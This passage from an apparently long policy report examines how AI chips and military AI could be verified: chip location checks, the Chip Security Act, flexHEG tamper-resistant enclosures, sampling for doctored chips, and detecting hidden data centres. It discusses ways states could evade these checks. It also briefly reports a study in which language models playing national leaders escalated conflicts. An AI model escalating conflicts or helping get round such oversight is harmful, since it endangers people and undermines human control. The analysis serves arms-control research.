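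Newer training methods weaken this idea because they exchange updates less often. A 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so sending a full set of updates at 1 gigabyte a second would take 20 seconds. That would badly delay training that exchanged updates after every step, but hardly affect training that did so every few hundred steps. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

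Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term. Nobody has worked out what speed limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. None of these limits would affect a team that retrains a model on one eight-GPU server.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips, but not checks on what they compute. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that manufacturers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion.

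Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, signals from the chip and company attestations. The attestations are sworn statements and carry no signature from a chip. If the Commerce Department accepts these statements alone, the Act will add little technical proof.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill as introduced excluded edge devices and consumer hardware. A small computer on a drone might therefore have no location check, even though it is much closer to the fighting than a server. The bill also prohibited features that disable a chip without due process and left measures such as slowing chips down for a later study.

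By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to keep these three chip bills in the final version, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the negotiations, and that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access.

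The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking of chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former physicist, also wants to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to do both. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he intends to propose compulsory licence checks next year.

### What Nvidia's software can report

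Nvidia already gives data centres part of what the Act calls for, free of charge. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, monitors the health of GPUs and estimates their location from network delays and other data. Nvidia describes the program on each server as open source and unable to change the server's settings. The program collects signed evidence from the GPU, which Nvidia's attestation service checks daily or on demand. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and for now customers cannot use it on a server in confidential computing mode.

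In early November Nvidia began requiring the software for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to some AI cloud companies elsewhere outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will support Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

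The software will be most useful for honest operators that want to show where their chips are, because a smuggler can leave it off. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software cannot identify smuggled stock on its own and does not send data directly to Nvidia. Nvidia, however, describes the program as sending data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Perhaps the company means that its staff do not automatically see each customer's locations.

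On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. A compulsory location check could have raised an alarm when those servers stopped responding from Malaysia, but it could not have switched them off.

### Objections and fears of back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. As a cosponsor, he has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that locating a cooperative customer's chips is infeasible. The association has a stronger case that the method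 is untested against owners who want to falsify their chips' location.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says trade groups want proof at global scale before the law takes effect, and objects that nobody can provide it until companies have deployed the technology. A trial in a few high-risk countries would be a sensible compromise, and Nvidia's November requirement for its partners in Southeast Asia is already close to such a trial.

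Nvidia opposes mandatory controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Critics compare such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that let officials obtain users' keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass that access. The comparison fits a remote off-switch better than a location check, because a location check reveals much less and gives nobody control of the chip.

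A location check still adds code that answers messages from outside, and a flaw in it could affect every chip of the same model. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's processors showed how long a fault in security firmware can last. O'Gara and colleagues, who include several hardware-security specialists, warn that poorly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or help governments spy on their citizens. Publishing the code would help outsiders look for flaws, and limiting each reply to the chip's identity and the time it took would reduce the information it reveals.

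China has treated location tracking as a security threat. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. The regulator cited unnamed US experts as saying that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could "remotely shut down the technology". Beijing has an interest in moving buyers to Chinese chips, but a government doesn't need proof of a back door to avoid hardware from a company subject to a rival's laws. American laws that require tracking will make it easier to argue for avoiding that hardware.

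### How much would this reveal about military use?

None of these mechanisms was designed to recognise a weapon. For example, a contractor could rent one GPU in a commercial data centre in Jakarta to fine-tune a model that picks out tanks in drone footage.

| Mechanism | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| Location check | The GPU is in Indonesia, where its owner said it would be |
| Meter | The job used very little computation |
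| Workload classifier | The customer is probably training a model |
| Expiring licence | The GPU's owner has a valid licence |
| Limit on linking chips | Nothing, because the job needs only one GPU |

The readings would all be accurate but would give the operator no reason to refuse the job. The racks in Indonesia that INF Tech used from Shanghai would also have passed a location check, because the chips never moved. Even for chips that a military owns, each extra millisecond of delay adds at least 100 km to the possible distance, so the check could not tell a university from an air base across the road.

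The amount of computing a customer rents is more informative when the project is large. If a little-known company rented 5,000 GPUs for three months, officials would have reason to ask who was paying and what for. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking a customer's declared use against its known line of business, but rate the method's effectiveness as low. A company that makes both farm drones and military drones could truthfully describe itself as an agricultural business.

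A TEE could in principle go further by running an approved scanner over the customer's training data and reporting only whether it found military material. The scanner would make mistakes, as the filters on military systems do, and a careful contractor could evade it by keeping military material off the rented GPU. For example, the contractor could use the GPU to train a model to recognise vehicles from ordinary traffic photographs, then train it further on pictures of tanks using its own computer.

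## Could rival states use attestation to check each other's military AI?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that people should take part in any military decision made with AI. If each country wanted proof that the other's armed drones could not fire without a person's approval, the drones could send signed evidence that their approval software was switched on. But neither government would have much reason to believe the evidence it received.

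Each state would be relying on the other country's chip makers and on a hash of software it had never examined. Neither would want to hand over that software, because the code might show an enemy how to deceive its drones. Either could also keep other drones secret.

### Why missiles were easier to check

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors handled a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned the SS-20 and not the SS-25. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which give off neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons, with little disruption to the base.

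The inspectors did not have to trust a message from the missile. Experts on both sides understood the physics and could judge whether a reading was sound. Changing the warheads would also have taken time and equipment.

A drone that needs approval to fire and one that doesn't may have identical hardware and differ only in a settings file. A detector outside the casing would not show the difference, and a technician could change the file minutes after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, conclude that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Checking AI would require a computing system that every participating country trusted, and no such system exists.

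### A chip that neither side controls

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is a 2025 proposal for such a system, usually shortened to flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second computer, called a guarantee processor. The system would work like this:

1. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can therefore record what the chip does.
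2. The guarantee processor signs a claim about that activity, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train". Processors on many chips can combine their records into one claim without revealing the details.
3. It encrypts data leaving the enclosure so that only an approved recipient can read it.
4. If someone cuts into the enclosure, a separate detector erases the signing key. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

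The detector has no link to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger the detector remotely. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers fitted a circuit board between the processor and its memory. An attacker could not simply do that here, because the memory is inside the enclosure.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run unless a group of governments had signed an approval. A military would be much more likely to accept a version that only reports, because a rival could not then stop its computers by withholding a signature.

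#### Who would build it?

The designers want the whole system to be open source so that any government can inspect it. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it, and a weakness hidden in the design may still be hard to spot. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites two US encryption standards that the National Security Agency was suspected of deliberately weakening. The paper considers several ways for countries that distrust each other to divide the work.

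| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing design | International experts review a security chip already in use | Commercial chips face weaker attackers, and reviewers may miss a planted flaw |
| Design a new one together | Each side must justify every design choice to the other | It takes time and close cooperation |
| Use two guarantee processors | Each bloc makes one, and the device locks if their outputs differ | Both sides must still trust the part that compares the outputs |
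| Build each other's enclosures | Bloc A makes the enclosures for bloc B's chips, and B makes A's | The builder might hide a way in |

Having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips makes good use of their distrust, because each wants an enclosure that the other cannot open. The builder would have no access to the finished chips, so it could not use a hidden way in. That could work in a guarded data centre, but it would be risky on a drone, because a country that shot one down would then hold a device whose enclosure it had designed.

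The designers advise against using this method for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in it might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Duplicate processors avoid this risk. The designers suggest protecting the part that compares them with several nested enclosures made by different blocs. They expect the extra hardware to be affordable if security remains a small part of the price of an AI chip, perhaps 10 per cent instead of 5.

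### The proposed military uses

A state could use flexHEG to show that a civilian model stays in civilian data centres. The model's developer would train it on flexHEG chips, which would release the weights only in encrypted form. Only listed chips in known civilian buildings could decrypt them. A rival that trusted the chips and had inspected the buildings could be fairly confident that nobody had copied the model onto a drone.

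However, a headquarters could send questions to the civilian data centre and use the answers to plan an attack without the weights ever leaving the building. The army could also train another model on those answers. The guarantee therefore provides more assurance about weapons that must work without a connection than about military planning.

Armed forces could also make claims about models they train themselves, for example that they had avoided a risky training method. The data centre could be air-gapped, with only short signed statements leaving it. These checks would probably be easier to arrange than checks on weapons, because the chips stay in a building that inspectors can revisit.

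For drones, the guarantee processor would confirm that the approval rule was part of the system's configuration. The designers call this use more speculative and doubt that anyone could keep the chip in place, because a technician could replace it with an unrestricted one during a conflict. They describe preventing this as "a very difficult problem". Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chip really controlled the weapon, without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

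Even with the right chip installed, a state could stop sending evidence at any time. The designers think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond to a refusal by withholding its own evidence. That is plausible in peacetime or early in a crisis, when both governments may want to avoid an accidental attack. It is less plausible once they are fighting, because neither has much to lose by stopping.

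The most ambitious military idea in the proposal is a drone whose language model refuses to take part in offensive action. The proposal's designers rank this among their most speculative suggestions. They admit that a chip would struggle to tell whether it was controlling a drone, and would find it even harder to tell whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

### How many doctored chips would inspectors find?

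A state might secretly add a back door to some guarantee processors during manufacture. To deter this, the designers suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. Inspectors would try to make each sampled device misbehave, check that it disabled itself when someone tampered with it, and compare detailed images of the chip with the published design.

If inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices, one compromised device escapes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* compromised devices escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

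chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a batch of 1,000 compromised devices:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

This assumes that the tests detect every compromised device they examine. The last column of the table shows the results if they detect only half.

| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if the tests miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
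| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of doctored chips to train a frontier model in secret, but ten doctored chips would almost certainly go undetected, and they could be enough to retrain a small model for military use. The designers note that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

Inspectors would have to sample almost a tenth of all production to have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of ten. Detailed imaging can destroy a chip, so this would be very expensive. Repeated inspections of devices already in use would help a little. If inspectors checked a different 1 in 1,000 devices every month for a year, the chance of finding one of the ten would rise to about 11 per cent.

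The designers' cheaper defence is to assign finished devices to customers at random. A state that doctored ten chips and bought a tenth of the output could expect to receive only one of them. Random assignment would not help if the state made chips for its own weapons in its own factory. Foreign inspectors would then have to work inside that factory, and the designers propose keeping a representative of each major bloc on site.

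### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent ways of checking an agreement, so inspectors would not have to rely on chips alone. They divide the problem into confirming that a state has described its declared work accurately and confirming that it has no undeclared work.

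| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Keep traces of what the chip did for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing | Both sides need a trusted set of computers on which to rerun jobs |
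| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues count flexHEG as a kind of network tap. They argue that each of the six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. But they expect states to be able to get around the chips, taps and sensors until much more research is done. For example, engineers still need a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. The flexHEG sampling plan also depends on such a method.

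The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but they would be weaker in a military setting because a soldier who told a rival power about a secret weapon could expect a long prison sentence or worse. A government is also unlikely to let foreigners question its weapons engineers freely. Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's permission, so they would probably do most of the early work.

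The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This suits an agreement on frontier training, but the proposal would not cover a drone or the single server on which a force retrained the drone's model.

### Systems that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that finding hidden computers is likely to become impossible before the other parts of verification do. Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, examines what outsiders could detect as a facility shrinks, measuring its size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its computing power.

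| Size in H100s | Power use | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on that single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that states aren't hiding their data centres. If a state did, they think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

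A cluster of about 758 H100s, the threshold in the November export rule, could train a capable language model but would be far too small to stand out from the air.

Counting chips is more promising than looking for buildings, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory for this reason. But many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A state would need only a tiny fraction of these for a secret military programme.

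Small processors on drones are even harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only data-centre AI chips. A country could show inspectors 500 drones with approved chips and keep 500 others in storage. It could also convert civilian drones during a war. The flexHEG designers expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden sites, as they have for undeclared nuclear facilities, but accept that nobody could conclusively prove there were none.

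### How long would it take to prepare?

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for treaties are the least developed. FlexHEG's verifiable claims still need research, and no prototype exists of a system that would let several governments jointly approve a training run. If new chips took as long to develop and deploy as on-chip meters, a treaty that depended on them might have to wait five and a half to eight years.

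*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of one version of flexHEG. It estimates that engineers could design and test it in under two years, then add it to existing chips, which would avoid the long wait for new chips to replace old ones. But the estimate dates from November 2024, and Ansari still found no working prototype well over a year later.

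Ansari considers only physical inspections usable now. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, install cameras and seal the equipment. Ansari also argues that chips need not be perfectly tamper-proof. As in nuclear inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave a trace, because a state that expects to be caught may decide not to try. This makes sense for a data centre that inspectors visit every month, but they would find a broken seal on a drone only after the drone had flown, if at all.

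An agreement may also become harder to keep while states wait for better technology. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted would catch up and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it restarted two years later.

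More frequent monitoring can make up for the lost time, but at some point it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries carry out verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, not to estimate what the United States and China would do.

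The model is about frontier training, but its reasoning suggests that limits on military AI would be harder to verify. A country that broke a training pause would need months to gain an advantage, while a drone unit could switch off an approval rule in minutes. A rival state might not find out until the drones attacked.

### What the November statements would need

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ on what was promised. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's 20 November interview with CNBC, in which he described the agreement in several ways. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

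VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Each wording would let a government claim it had complied while changing very little. The last column gives an example of a narrower rule that engineers could build into a weapon and inspectors could test.

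| Wording | An easy way to comply | A rule that inspectors could test |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | An officer watches a screen while the system chooses targets | The weapon fires only after an operator signs an order for that target |
| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | A general orders the attack and the drones choose every target | No group of more than 20 armed drones takes off without a signed order that sets the area, the time and the permitted targets |
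| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | Someone can switch the system off | The weapon obeys a signed stop order within five seconds, and locks if it loses contact |

The two governments would have to write down a rule of this kind and list the weapons it covers. They would also have to agree who may inspect those weapons, what evidence each side must provide and how often, and what happens when evidence is missing, since a jammed drone and a drone whose owner has stopped cooperating would both go silent. Until they had agreed on all this, there would be no approved configuration whose hash a guarantee processor could report.

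Like an approval click, the signature would not prove that a person had made the decision. A commander in a hurry could give the operator's key to a program that approved every request. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's advice.

That advice may be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played military and foreign-policy leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. An officer who approved such a model's plan without question would satisfy both of Bessent's wordings.

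Fujimoto and Benz also recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. He judged the warning false and did not pass it on, although procedure required him to. Investigators later found that sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. His involvement mattered because he was willing to disbelieve the system, and no inspector could measure that willingness in a drone operator.

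### Is it worth trying?

Sceptics argue that a government that opens its weapons to inspection may reveal weaknesses that an enemy can use. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this as a common criticism of arms control. They also cite the views that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power, and that it is futile because it does not change the interests that divide countries.

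The Biological Weapons Convention supports the sceptics, because countries have never agreed on a formal system for verifying compliance, despite decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the global spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of the same technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, since software is intangible and changes quickly.

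The politics are no easier between Washington and Beijing. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. They also argue that each country has a selfish reason to want people in charge of its enemy's weapons, because an autonomous system might be worse. This shared interest gives the November agreement some chance of becoming more than a statement, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking compliance.

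They concede that it may be too early for arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which increase openness without limiting weapons. They also suggest studying limits on the computing power used for military AI, on the theory that more computing power means more risk. That theory looks doubtful for weapons, because a small model on a drone can choose a target.

FlexHEG and the six-layer proposal partly address the worry about secrecy, since a chip can sign one narrow claim and keep the rest hidden. This is convincing for a data centre, where inspectors need to see the enclosures and seals but not the programs. It is much less convincing for a drone, because inspectors would have to trace the wiring between the chip and the weapon to confirm that one controls the other, and that wiring is what the owner would least want an enemy to understand.

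The two countries could therefore begin with a small civilian cluster that holds no military secrets. Each could build the enclosures for half of the chips, then try to break into the enclosures the other built.
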